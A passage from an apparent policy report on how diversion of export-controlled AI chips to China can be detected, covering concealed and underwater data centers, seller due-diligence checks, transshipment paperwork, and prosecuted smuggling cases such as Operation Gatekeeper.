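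Analysts also try to set an upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster by counting the chips they can't trace to an owner. After they have traced as many as possible, perhaps a million would remain. That limit is too loose to help detect diversion, because a million chips is more than Epoch AI's median estimate of all the chips smuggled into China.

A site inside a mine or an excavated hillside would have no visible roof, but it would still have to release its heat. Sensors that pick up vibration or electromagnetic emissions could help, but they have to be near the site. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore see them as a way to confirm a suspicion, and of little use for searching a country. Network traffic is also a weak clue, because the heaviest traffic in a training run passes between servers inside the building.

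A more exotic option is to put the data center underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could run 100,000 H100e on the seabed. Power and cooling would be manageable, but repairs would be a much bigger problem. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Technicians often fix such faults by unplugging a part or cleaning a cable, which is hard to do inside a sealed capsule underwater.

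If someone did build such a site, satellites would probably not notice its heat. Teague and colleagues calculate the slowest current that would keep 200 MW of waste heat from warming the water by more than 0.3°C, which is within the natural variation at the surface. They assume that the heat spreads across a width of 100 meters and a depth of 10:

200,000,000 W ÷ (4,000,000 J per m³ per °C × 0.3°C × 100 m × 10 m) ≈ 0.17 m/s

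Coastal currents are usually much faster than that. But in very calm water, even 150 MW would warm the surface by at least 0.7°C, which a satellite might detect.

Underwater microphones could pick up the hum of the transformers, but probably only within 5 to 20 km. That would usually put the microphones inside the country's territorial waters, where ships and wind farms hum at the same frequencies.

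Construction would be easier to spot because observers can track the cable-laying ships and the few shipyards able to build the capsules. Only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables a site of this size would need.

Teague and colleagues consider an underwater site less likely than an underground one or one disguised as an ordinary industrial building. Existing underwater projects are also small. A partly submerged data center near Shanghai was running at 2.3 MW in May 2026. An underwater site would be extremely expensive for a company with a few thousand smuggled chips.

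### Seeing a building without knowing whose chips are inside

The more basic problem is that the owner of diverted chips can put them in a publicly known data center, next to chips that it bought lawfully. Epoch AI says that even a perfect analysis of a data center might not show who uses it. Its entry for Google Omaha lists Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as "speculative", although the site is in Nebraska and belongs to one of the world's most closely watched companies.

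The data centers that Chinese companies planned in Xinjiang, in the far west of China, are a useful test. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that companies intended to buy more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips for about 40 sites there and in neighboring Qinghai. Bloomberg's *China's Got Big Plans for AI* (2025) explains that its data journalists worked from investment and tax documents and company filings. A reporter then traveled to Yiwu, the county with the largest project.

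According to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*, about 70 percent of the capacity was due to go to a single state-owned site in Yiwu. The other 38 projects would share the rest. If all the chips were H100s in eight-chip servers, the power needed would be:

- Yiwu: 80,500 ÷ 8 × 10.2 kW = 103 MW, × 1.5 for cooling = 154 MW
- Average of the others: 34,500 ÷ 38 = about 900 chips, or 1.7 MW with cooling

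A satellite search could hardly miss a finished site of the size planned for Yiwu, but it could easily miss one of average size among the other 38. Nyocor, a company that planned one of the larger sites among those 38, intended to install 625 servers with 5,000 H100s in total. With cooling, they would need almost 10 MW, which is very close to the supposed detection limit.

The building at Yiwu was not hard to find, though. Local authorities had approved it, and officials were advertising the region's cheap electricity to investors. The documents named the chips the operator planned to use, whereas a picture of the cooling equipment could not have distinguished H100s from Chinese chips with the same total power draw.

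But those documents recorded plans, and Tom's Hardware notes that there was no direct proof the companies had obtained the chips. People familiar with US investigations told Bloomberg they doubted any smuggling network could supply more than 100,000 chips. Two senior Biden administration officials had estimated that all of China had about 25,000 restricted chips. Epoch AI's later estimate suggests that figure was much too low, but it does not show that any particular shipment went to Xinjiang.

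If satellite images showed that Yiwu had only enough cooling for 20 MW, the site could not be running 80,500 H100s at full power, regardless of its permits. Infrared images taken over several months could show whether it was running at all. Together, these images could help investigators decide whether to look into the plan further, though they would not prove diversion.

A later search of government records in Xinjiang did not confirm that the restricted chips were there. For *Hardwired Repression*, a study for the US nonprofit research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) searched records of about 420,000 projects approved by authorities in the region for mentions of data centers. The chips named in the matching records were below the export control threshold. Kondi cites Bloomberg for the presence of restricted chips in the region.

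That is not strong evidence against Bloomberg's findings, since a project record doesn't have to name every chip a site will use. But the records can be specific. One contract, for a surveillance system at a vocational school, listed ten desktop computers and the exact model of their graphics cards, details that nobody could learn from outside the building.

In *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), C4ADS examined contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and identified at least 56 restricted chips that universities and research institutes had bought for about $1.7 million. One buyer, a state-owned telecommunications institute, had obtained four A100s. The 56 chips would fill seven servers, but they were spread over several institutions. C4ADS cautions that its counts almost certainly understate the total because they include only chips named in the available documents.

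Documents can reveal purchases thousands of times smaller than anything a satellite could find, but only when the buyer has to publish them, a requirement that mostly applies to public institutions. A private company buying from a dealer may leave no public record in China, and Beijing could restrict access to the records that do exist.

### Bitcoin mines and enrichment plants

Two older searches for hidden equipment give some idea of what to expect. One is China's attempt to get rid of bitcoin mining, which it banned in 2021. The Chinese authorities had advantages that American investigators lack, including control of the grid and the power to enter any building.

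Even so, a lot of mining survived. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance uses the internet addresses from which miners join shared pools to estimate where mining takes place. It put China's share of the world's bitcoin computing at zero in July and August 2021, and at about 22 percent in September. Its researchers thought that many miners had probably never stopped and had hidden their locations for a while. The whole bitcoin network drew roughly 10 GW or more at the time, so a fifth would be at least 2 GW, which is more than the 1.3 GW that 660,000 H100s would need with cooling.

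Local officials may have tolerated some of these miners, so this may not have been purely a failure of detection. Mining is also easier to spread across many sites than AI training, because mining machines barely need to communicate with one another. But a company that uses its chips to answer customers' questions can spread them out too. AI data centers also lack the signal behind the Cambridge researchers' estimate, because they don't need to join a public pool.

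Uranium enrichment is the other precedent. Early plants used a process called gaseous diffusion, which needed so much electricity that they were impossible to overlook. Gas centrifuges use about 50 kWh for each separative work unit, the standard measure of enrichment effort, or roughly a fiftieth as much. Making enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 units:

- Energy: 5,000 × 50 kWh = 250,000 kWh
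- Average power over a year: 250,000 ÷ 8,760 hours = 29 kW

Three H100 servers draw slightly more than that. Less efficient centrifuges might need several times as much, but their electricity use still wouldn't stand out from that of ordinary commercial buildings. An Iranian opposition group publicly exposed the enrichment site at Natanz in 2002. In 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed another site, inside a mountain at Fordow. Western officials said their intelligence agencies had been watching it for years. Neither discovery seems to have depended on measuring electricity use.

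AI chips are easier to find than centrifuges because they use much more power. A thousand H100s need about 1.9 MW with cooling, more than 60 times as much as the enrichment plant in this example. But once nuclear inspectors reach a suspect site, they can wipe surfaces for dust and test it for traces of enriched uranium. An investigator looking for diverted chips has no such test and needs the chips' serial numbers, and getting those usually requires access to the building or the machines.

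## Front companies and the checks made at the point of sale

Before a server leaves the warehouse, the seller has its serial numbers and can ask who is buying it, what they will use it for and where it will go. In theory, that makes the sale the easiest place to stop diversion.

A seller can do what the law requires and still supply a smuggler, because a front company is set up to pass as an ordinary customer. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on December 3, 2026, that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. He also maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls, as Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing*.

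### How a concealed buyer gets the servers

Buying through a front company takes two sales. In the first, a company with no obvious link to China orders servers and states that it, or a named customer in a permitted country, will use them. The seller checks the names against government lists, finds no match and ships the servers. The company then resells them to the real buyer. The original seller takes part only in the first sale and has to judge from it whether the servers will be resold.

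Until November 2026, the first sale needed no license if the customer was a local company in Thailand, Malaysia or Singapore, so no official reviewed it beforehand. The new BIS rule requires a license for those three countries as well as Indonesia and Brazil. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule excludes qualifying buyers with US headquarters, but the seller must report their purchases.

The first sale may also take place entirely inside the United States. *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, calls this a loophole. Chinese companies operating in the US can freely buy chips that require a license to ship to China.

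Hsu, a buyer who has since signed a plea agreement, initially agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100s and H200s from Lenovo for about $160 million through a company called Hao Global. According to The Wire China, Lenovo called this a "standard U.S. domestic sale" to a customer that had falsified its identity, paperwork and compliance assurances.

### What the law expects a seller to notice

BIS can fine a company for exporting without a required license even if the company made an honest mistake. The "knowledge" that would make the company liable for a customer's later resale includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen, not just certainty. Officials can infer that awareness if the seller consciously disregarded facts it had or willfully avoided facts it could have had. For a criminal conviction, prosecutors must prove that the defendant broke the law willfully.

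BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* explains how sellers should apply the knowledge standard. If nothing about an order is suspicious, the seller may rely on what the customer says and has no general duty to verify it. A warning sign, or "red flag", creates a duty to inquire. If the answers don't explain the red flag, the seller should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS, for example in a license application. A seller that goes ahead anyway risks being found to have had "knowledge" of a violation.

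Deliberate ignorance, which BIS calls "self-blinding", would usually make the offense worse. One example is telling sales staff to steer customers away from discussing end use. One employee's knowledge can count as the company's.

The supplement lists 29 red flags, many of them for other industries (for example, a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers). In May 2025, BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added 11 for AI chips. The table groups the most relevant red flags from both lists by what a seller can check. The Entity List is BIS's list of foreign parties that need a license for goods others can buy freely.

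| What the seller can check | Warning signs |
|---|---|
| Ownership | The customer won't say where its parent company has its headquarters, or shares senior managers with a company on the Entity List |
| Line of business | The product doesn't fit the business, or the customer has little business background or online presence |
| Purchase history | The customer bought no AI chips before October 2022, or far more afterwards |
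| Payment | The customer offers cash for a very expensive item that buyers normally finance |
| Delivery address | The address is a home, a law office, a virtual office or a freight company |
| Stated site | The data center can't confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run the servers |

Some of these signs are much more useful than others. The purchase history sign fits almost every AI cloud company founded since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so a seller that treated it as decisive would turn away most of its new customers.

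Checking the data center is a better test because a front company can't easily produce several megawatts of spare power. BIS recommends that the seller get written confirmation from the data center that the end user may operate there and that the building can run the servers. It also recommends a visit by the seller or an independent auditor. BIS says data centers of 10 MW or more, enough to power about 5,200 H100s, deserve extra scrutiny.

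### Khan, Iran and Russia

Governments have decades of experience with front companies, most of it from nuclear and military goods.

A. Q. Khan, the metallurgist who led Pakistan's uranium enrichment program, ran a network that sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya between about 1987 and 2003. Libya's order was the most ambitious, with parts for 10,000 centrifuges. According to a Malaysian police report of February 2004, a local manufacturer, Scomi Precision Engineering, made parts worth 13 million ringgit (about $3.4 million) for a customer in Dubai and shipped them in four consignments between December 2002 and August 2003. Scomi said it had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry.

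American and British intelligence agencies exposed Khan's network by getting sources inside it. In October 2003 they had the ship BBC China diverted to Italy, where officials removed five containers of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Another container still reached Libya the following March. By then Libya had given up its program and Khan had confessed on television, which ended the supply line to Libya. But the International Institute for Strategic Studies concluded in *Nuclear Black Markets* (2007) that some of Khan's associates had escaped the police and could go back into business.

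Iran got its first centrifuge designs and parts from Khan's network, then built up its own purchasing. One well-documented example involves pressure gauges from MKS Instruments, a Massachusetts company that needed a US license to export them to China. According to the US Justice Department, Qiang Hu, a sales manager at the company's Shanghai subsidiary, and his associates obtained licenses in the names of front companies and of real customers who knew nothing about it. Between 2007 and 2012 they sent thousands of gauges, worth more than $6.5 million, to unauthorized buyers. Hu pleaded guilty, as did Sihai Cheng, a Chinese businessman whom prosecutors linked to more than 1,000 gauges that went on to Iran.

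The evidence included public photographs of the enrichment plant at Natanz that showed MKS gauges attached to the centrifuges. The arrests did not stop Iran's program, which had about 19,000 centrifuges installed by the end of 2013. In 2014 a United Nations panel reported that it was seeing fewer illicit purchase attempts, but it couldn't tell whether Iran was buying less or hiding its purchases better.

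This case is evidence against expecting licensing to solve the problem of front companies. American officials reviewed the applications and approved them because an employee of the seller had filled in the customer's name.

Russia's purchases have been much larger. The United States and its allies restricted chip sales to Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, yet Ukrainian investigators have counted 2,797 foreign components in Russian weapons, 72 percent of them of US origin. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) also reports that Russia imported $8.8 billion of goods needed for military production between January and October 2023. The Kyiv School of Economics, working from trade records, put this only about 10 percent below the pre-sanctions level.

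Parts found in missile wreckage and shipments recorded in customs data revealed the Russian trade without anyone having to infiltrate a network, yet the trade has continued. In March 2024, BIS began sending companies letters listing foreign firms that, according to commercial trade data, had been diverting high-priority goods to Russia.

### What carries over to AI chips

AI chips are in some ways easier to control at the point of sale than the goods in these three cases. Khan's network could have centrifuge parts made in an ordinary machine shop, but no workshop in Malaysia can make an H100. All Nvidia accelerators originally come from Nvidia, so one company has a chance to check large orders placed with many different server builders.

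An order for hundreds of AI servers is also valuable enough to justify an investigation. Spending $100,000 to check a $170 million order would add 0.06 percent to its cost. The parts in Russian missiles are harder to check because they are mostly cheap and also go into cars and household appliances. Gerut cites a figure of nearly one trillion chips sold worldwide each year, and sellers can't investigate every box of microcontrollers.

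Serial numbers also help, though mostly after a server has been diverted. If investigators find the server with its original labels and electronic records intact, they can trace it to the first sale. A cheap microcontroller usually has only a batch code, which may point to thousands of buyers.

The large lawful market for AI chips makes front companies harder for sellers to spot. A new cloud company in Thailand or Malaysia that wants 600 AI servers looks like dozens of others. By contrast, an order for thousands of centrifuge parts should seem strange to a well-informed seller, because very few companies have an honest use for them. The many small resellers of AI chips also make checks less reliable, because any of them can be careless or dishonest.

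Two findings from the older cases seem to apply to AI chips. The seller's own staff may be part of the scheme, as at MKS, and exposing one network doesn't remove the demand that supported it. It is less clear whether intelligence agencies will put as much effort into AI chips as they put into Khan's network. Because these cases all came to light, they are also weak evidence of how many other networks went unnoticed.

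### Janford Realtor

Prosecutors said that Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, had never completed a property deal despite its name, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

In November 2025, US prosecutors charged four people with using Janford to send Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) names two of them, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, as Janford's owners. A third, Brian Raymond, allegedly supplied the chips through his electronics company in Alabama. Fortune (2025) adds that the group allegedly found customers in China before placing orders through Janford and another American company. No court has ruled on these allegations.

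Prosecutors say that 400 A100s reached China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped an export of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and another of 50 separate H200s. The defendants allegedly received more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China.

The case is small. An A100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 5,000, a little under a third of the H100's. If each of the ten supercomputers held eight H100s, the totals would be:

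- Exported: 400 A100s × 0.315 = 126 H100e
- Stopped: 10 × 8 H100s + 50 H200s = 130 H100e

Together that is about a quarter of the 1,000 H100e that counts as large-scale diversion here.

Janford should have failed a basic check. FOX 13 News' *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China* quotes the US attorney, Gregory Kehoe, asking what a Tampa realty company was doing sending GPUs to Malaysia and Thailand. Any seller could have asked the same question after a few minutes of research. But if the allegations are true, the person best placed to ask it was Raymond, who was part of the scheme. A manufacturer or distributor further up the chain would presumably have seen only an Alabama electronics company buying electronics.

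### The order for 750 servers

In the second case, the seller was apparently not in on the scheme. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English with conspiring to buy servers in the name of Thai companies and send them to China. The charges remain allegations. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* gives this account of the order:

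- October 2023: English orders 750 servers for about $170 million from a California company, on behalf of a company in Thailand. Of these, 600 contain chips that need a license for China. He signs a certification that the servers are not going there.
- January 2024: English pays over $20 million in advance. Before a compliance review, he asks the seller to add Zheng and Kelly to an email thread. The seller replies that Zheng's company is in China and that it is "odd" that nobody from the Thai company is on the thread.
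- February 2024: The chip manufacturer tries to verify the end user in Thailand and fails. The sale does not go through.
- April 2024: English tries to order another 500 servers for a second Thai company, and signs another end-user certification. That deal fails too.

CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reports that the seller was probably Super Micro and the chip manufacturer was probably Nvidia. It lists the order under review in January as 232 servers worth $61.8 million, so the original order may have shrunk by then. The seller put the order on hold and refunded the advance payment.

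Nvidia told CRN that the complaint showed its due diligence "works well". That is a fair reading for these two orders. None of the 600 controlled servers shipped. With eight H100s each, they would have held 4,800 H100e, far more than Janford ever handled. English also allegedly complained in a message that the suppliers "are very strict who gets these".

However, luck probably played a part. The first objection in the public account came three months after the order, and only because English asked to copy in a man with a company in China, which a more careful buyer would not have done. The manufacturer's attempt to verify the end user is more encouraging, since it didn't obviously depend on the buyer's mistake.

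A question about the site might have settled the matter sooner. At 10.2 kW each, and with the usual allowance for cooling, 600 H100 servers need:

600 × 10.2 kW × 1.5 = 9.2 MW

The Thai company would have had to name a building with that much spare power, and the seller could have called the building's operator. BIS did not advise sellers to make this check until a year and a half after the order.

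Contrary to Nvidia, FDD concludes that industry self-policing has clearly failed. It relies on the much larger Super Micro case, in which people at the seller itself were charged. EconoTimes reports that one defendant, the broker Willy Sun, pleaded guilty in November 2026, while the company's co-founder, Wally Liaw, has pleaded not guilty. The two cases are compatible, because a seller's checks can stop an outsider with a poor cover story but are of little use when senior staff want the sale to go through.

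### Stricter checks and independent audits

Avellar and Grunewald propose enhanced know-your-customer (KYC) checks for high-risk orders. The seller or an approved auditor would collect the customer's full ownership structure, the names of its directors and the address where the chips will run. They would then search for links to restricted companies, probably with commercial software that maps corporate ownership, and file a signed statement with BIS.

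Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of these checks as medium, meaning they provide real assurance but a sophisticated buyer could get around them. They rate comparing the order with the customer's line of business as low, because a moderately resourced buyer could set up or acquire a company with a suitable business. The ratings are the authors' judgment and do not come from tests.

Even the low-rated check has some value, because Janford, a realty company, would have failed it. Simple checks catch careless people, and some of the people charged so far seem to have been quite careless. Schemes that move tens of thousands of chips are less likely to use a realty company as a front.

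Smugglers refused by one seller can also try another, which raises their chance of success. Suppose, using an invented figure, that each seller's check stops 70 percent of front companies, and that a network approaches five sellers in turn. If the checks are independent, the chance that at least one of them sells is 83 percent (1 − 0.7⁵). Sellers could counter this by learning about each other's refusals, perhaps through letters like those BIS sends about Russia. Nvidia could also vet every large order itself, since all five sellers would need its chips.

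Independent audits of KYC checks address a different weakness, the seller's financial interest in the sale. An auditor approved by BIS would confirm that the seller had made the required checks and hadn't avoided inconvenient facts. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as medium too. Sellers already have some reason to be careful. Gerut reports that Applied Materials, which makes chip manufacturing equipment, received a $252 million penalty for illegally shipping $126 million of equipment to China. But penalties work only if officials discover the violations, which audits would make more likely.

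BIS has no system for approving such auditors yet. The proposed audits also depend on sellers reporting which customers have bought enough chips to require a check. BIS would compare these reports with export licenses and shipping records to catch omissions. A sale from an Alabama electronics company to a Florida realtor would appear in neither, so the scheme would need to cover large domestic sales to catch a case like Janford.

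Even a perfect check before the sale can't show what happens later. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that KYC does not work as continuing surveillance. An honest customer can go bankrupt and sell its servers, or a Chinese company can buy the customer. The seller can check again only if someone asks for repairs or upgrades. BIS treats such a request as a red flag when the seller has reason to doubt that the equipment had a required license. Nvidia says it doesn't service diverted systems, so their owners have good reason not to request service.

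That is a strong argument against relying on KYC alone, but a good check also produces records that later checks need. The buyer must name an end user and give an address that an inspector can visit, and a buyer who lies leaves a signed false statement. English's certifications didn't stop either order by themselves, but they are now part of the case against him.

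## Transshipment, customs checks and trade data

Customs officers know exported servers mainly from their paperwork, and checking for false documents can miss transshipment. Almost every document can be accurate, because the servers do go to Malaysia or Singapore before someone sends them on to China.

### The documents for one shipment

Suppose a California company sells AI servers to a company in Kuala Lumpur, which resells them to a buyer in Shenzhen. The two journeys create roughly these documents:

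| Document | Who writes it | Who sees it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial invoice | California seller | Buyer, carrier, customs in both countries | Price and buyer |
| Packing list | California seller | Buyer, carrier, customs in both countries | Contents of each crate |
| Air waybill | Airline or freight company | Both companies, customs | Airports and recipient for this flight |
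| US export filing | California seller or its agent | US customs, Census Bureau, BIS | Product codes, value, final recipient and country |
| Malaysian import declaration | Malaysian buyer or its agent | Malaysian customs | Product code, value, origin |
| Second invoice, waybill and export declaration | Malaysian company and its carrier | Malaysian customs, then Chinese customs | The resale and the flight to China |

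Only the final recipient and country on the US export filing have to be false, and the person who files them may believe they are true. The Malaysian company did buy the servers, and the plane did land in Kuala Lumpur. The second invoice names the Malaysian company as the seller and doesn't have to mention California.

Comparing the two sets of papers would expose the resale, but US officials receive one set and Malaysian officials the other. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies asked importing governments to certify that controlled goods had arrived. In this example, such a certificate would also have been true, because it covers only the arrival, not what happens a week later.

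The US government sees even less when the servers come from a factory in Taiwan. US export law still applies to them, but flying them from Taipei to Kuala Lumpur creates no US export filing, so American officials have to get the records from Taiwan, Malaysia or the companies.

The country where a customer is billed can also differ from the country where the goods are shipped. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia attributed 18 percent of its revenue to Singapore because it billed customers there, but goods it shipped there accounted for less than 2 percent. Many multinational companies handle their invoices in Singapore, so the gap is not evidence of smuggling, but it does mean that nobody can measure the flow of chips through Singapore from sales figures.

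Until November 2026, an officer who read such a file in full would usually have found nothing to object to. EconoTimes reports that in one Los Angeles prosecution, the paperwork for goods labeled for Malaysia or Singapore appeared valid when the goods left the United States, because exports to either country did not need a license at the time.

### Why customs codes don't identify an AI server

Customs services classify goods with the Harmonized System, a list of six-digit codes that nearly all countries use. Countries add digits for their own tariffs and statistics. A server usually falls under 8471.50, which covers processing units for computers. Circuit boards and other computer parts go under 8473.30, and bare processors go under 8542.31.

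Customs codes classify goods by type, not computing speed, so a server with eight H100s can have the same code as one that handles a small company's email.

US export filings also include an export control classification number, which does depend on performance. Morrison Foerster lists the main numbers for AI hardware as 3A090 for controlled chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. Exporters choose the number themselves, so it identifies controlled hardware only if they report it correctly. Foreign customs services also use their own control lists, so the number may not appear in the paperwork for later legs of the journey.

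The declared value can be more revealing than the code. In one case described below, a buyer paid $10.8 million for 60 H100 baseboards. At 24 kg per board:

$10,800,000 ÷ (60 × 24 kg) = $7,500 per kilogram

Hardly any ordinary computer parts are worth as much by weight as AI chips. A simple program that divided declared value by weight could flag a shipment of AI chips whatever its customs code, but only if the sender had declared the true value. It would also flag lawful shipments of AI chips, so officers would still have to investigate each flagged shipment.

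### What re-export records can show

Re-exports are goods that a country imports and then exports without substantially changing them. Hong Kong and Singapore publish separate figures for re-exports, but many countries combine them with other exports. Cargo that only changes planes in a country usually doesn't appear in its trade statistics.

Trade totals can still show a surge. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear* reports that Taiwan exported $3.6 billion of graphics processors to Malaysia in the first quarter of 2025, almost as much as in all of 2024. March accounted for nearly $2 billion of the first-quarter total, more than three times the February figure.

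At $25,000 each, $3.6 billion would buy 144,000 H100s. But Malaysia was building many data centers at the time, and buyers had a lawful reason to hurry because the AI Diffusion Rule was due to limit their purchases from May. An analyst can't tell from the import total which chips were for a new Malaysian data center and which were on their way to Shenzhen. They would also need to know what left Malaysia afterwards, and those exports are recorded under codes that also cover ordinary servers.

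In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring a permit to export or transship high-performance AI chips of US origin, partly to get better records of chips leaving the country. The requirement improves records of shipments by exporters who describe their goods honestly. It also makes shipping without a permit an offense under Malaysian law, which local officers can enforce.

### Operation Gatekeeper

The best-documented transit case is Operation Gatekeeper, a Houston investigation. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, the buyer Alan Hao Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty. Two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, have pleaded not guilty, so the claims about their roles are still allegations.

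The Wire China reconstructed the shipments from court documents. The first was the 60 baseboards, which held 480 chips and were worth $10.8 million. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance team that the end user was in the United States. In November 2024 a logistics company collected the boards in North Carolina, took them to New York and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong. They got through Lenovo's checks, US export controls and two foreign airports with little difficulty.

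For the second purchase, Hsu named an AI company in Thailand as the end user. In February 2025, BIS agents in Atlanta stopped the first part of that order, 32 baseboards that would hold 256 chips. The check in transit succeeded, but Hsu continued the scheme through a network of warehouses around New York.

Workers there allegedly covered Nvidia's labels and barcodes with the name of a fake brand, SANDKYAN. Investigators found five deliveries relabeled this way. They say the group declared the goods as "adapters" and exported them to Canada, from where they probably went on to China. If so, the goods passed a US export check that relied on the exporter's own description.

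Somebody would have had to open a crate to catch this, but an episode in May 2025 suggests that it would not have taken much expertise. After a tip, agents removed the boards from a New Jersey warehouse. The smugglers thought thieves had taken them and offered $1 million to get them back, but first sent a team, which Yuan allegedly organized, to inspect the goods. The team opened the SANDKYAN boxes, compared the contents with photographs showing Nvidia labels, and were satisfied. A customs officer with the same photographs could probably have identified the boards too.

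Choosing which crates to open is the harder problem for customs. Officers inspect only a small share of cargo and rely heavily on declarations to select it, so they have little reason to open a box declared as adapters bound for Canada.

In *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025), the law firm Arnold & Porter recommends that companies consider asking even American buyers for end-user certificates. A certificate might not have stopped Hsu, who was willing to lie about the end user.

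### Freight companies as customers in two California cases

In August 2025, federal agents arrested Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, who ran a company near Los Angeles called ALX Solutions. The Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* describes at least 21 shipments to shipping and freight-forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia. Prosecutors allege that the chips were meant for China and that a December 2024 shipment was falsely labeled. The document reports no court decision on the charges.

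ALX bought more than 200 H100s from Super Micro between August 2023 and July 2024 and declared end users in Singapore and Japan, according to Devdiscourse's *Two Chinese nationals in California accused of illegally shipping Nvidia AI chips*. Those H100s are too few to count as large-scale diversion, although prosecutors value all the exports at tens of millions of dollars.

The shipments apparently passed the seller's check and left the United States at least 20 times without being stopped. The paper evidence against ALX was in its payment records. The companies that supposedly received the goods never paid for them, while companies in Hong Kong and China sent ALX numerous payments, including $1 million in January 2024. Customs officers would not normally see those payments, and the banks that would see them don't normally see the export filings.

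A much larger case followed on October 1, 2026, when agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, also near Los Angeles. Lui is charged with smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). IANS's *US man charged in $300 million China tech case* (2026) adds that the alleged scheme ran through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024 and used false end-user documents to deceive American manufacturers. The charges have not been proven.

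Under an order from January 2024, 27 servers worth about $7.6 million went from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. The packing list disclosed that they contained chips that needed a license for export to China, but that gave officers no reason to stop a shipment to Malaysia.

Two months later, in March 2024, an alleged co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian government official that the 27 servers had gone on to a buyer in China. So at least one official in the transit country allegedly knew of the diversion two and a half years before the arrest. The public accounts do not include what the official did with the information or when it reached Washington.

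If the other servers cost about the same, the whole scheme would come to:

- Price per server: $7.6 million ÷ 27 = $281,000
- Servers: $300 million ÷ $281,000 = about 1,070
- Chips, at eight per server: about 8,500

Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, reports that Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. Shipping companies normally earn money by moving servers and have little reason to buy them. ALX's freight companies, by contrast, received goods and paid nothing, but in both cases comparing bank transfers with shipping papers would have raised an obvious question about the payments.

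### Singapore and Taiwan

Prosecutors in Asia have also brought cases under their own countries' laws. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. Prosecutors valued the transactions at about $390 million. Singapore's law minister, K. Shanmugam, said that the servers had gone from Singapore to Malaysia and that the authorities did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination.

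By that account, the servers passed the suppliers' checks and left Singapore unhindered. Singapore has said that it has no legal obligation to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, so its prosecutors charged fraud and focused on the lie to the supplier. They did not have to prove that any server reached China.

Taiwan's case concerns newer hardware. On August 24, 2026, prosecutors in Keelung issued an indictment over 130 B300 servers, 74 of which allegedly entered China. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that nine people were charged, including one Nvidia employee and two Super Micro employees, while Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) reports eight.

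With eight chips each, the 74 servers would supply about 1,400 H100e, enough to count as large-scale diversion on their own, and would weigh about 15 tonnes packed. Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs* refers to a five-point strategy for exploiting and avoiding customs controls, which suggests that the exporters expected Taiwan's checks to be a real obstacle. If the allegations are true, the servers got past those checks and any controls the accused's employers had.

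### C4ADS's search of trade records

Prosecutors can obtain bank records and private messages, but outside researchers have to work with whatever customs data they can find. The most systematic such study, *Covert Compute* (C4ADS, September 2026), combines trade data from Southeast Asia with Chinese government records and company registers.

C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or an average of $268,000 each, roughly the price of one eight-chip server.

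*China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025), an earlier report by the open-source investigation group All Eyes on Wagner, found trade records showing that a Vietnamese electronics company sent 8 A100s to a Hong Kong company in July 2024 and 16 in October. The researchers looked up the recipient in the Hong Kong company register, and a press article then identified it as a purchasing subsidiary of a Shanghai-listed manufacturer.

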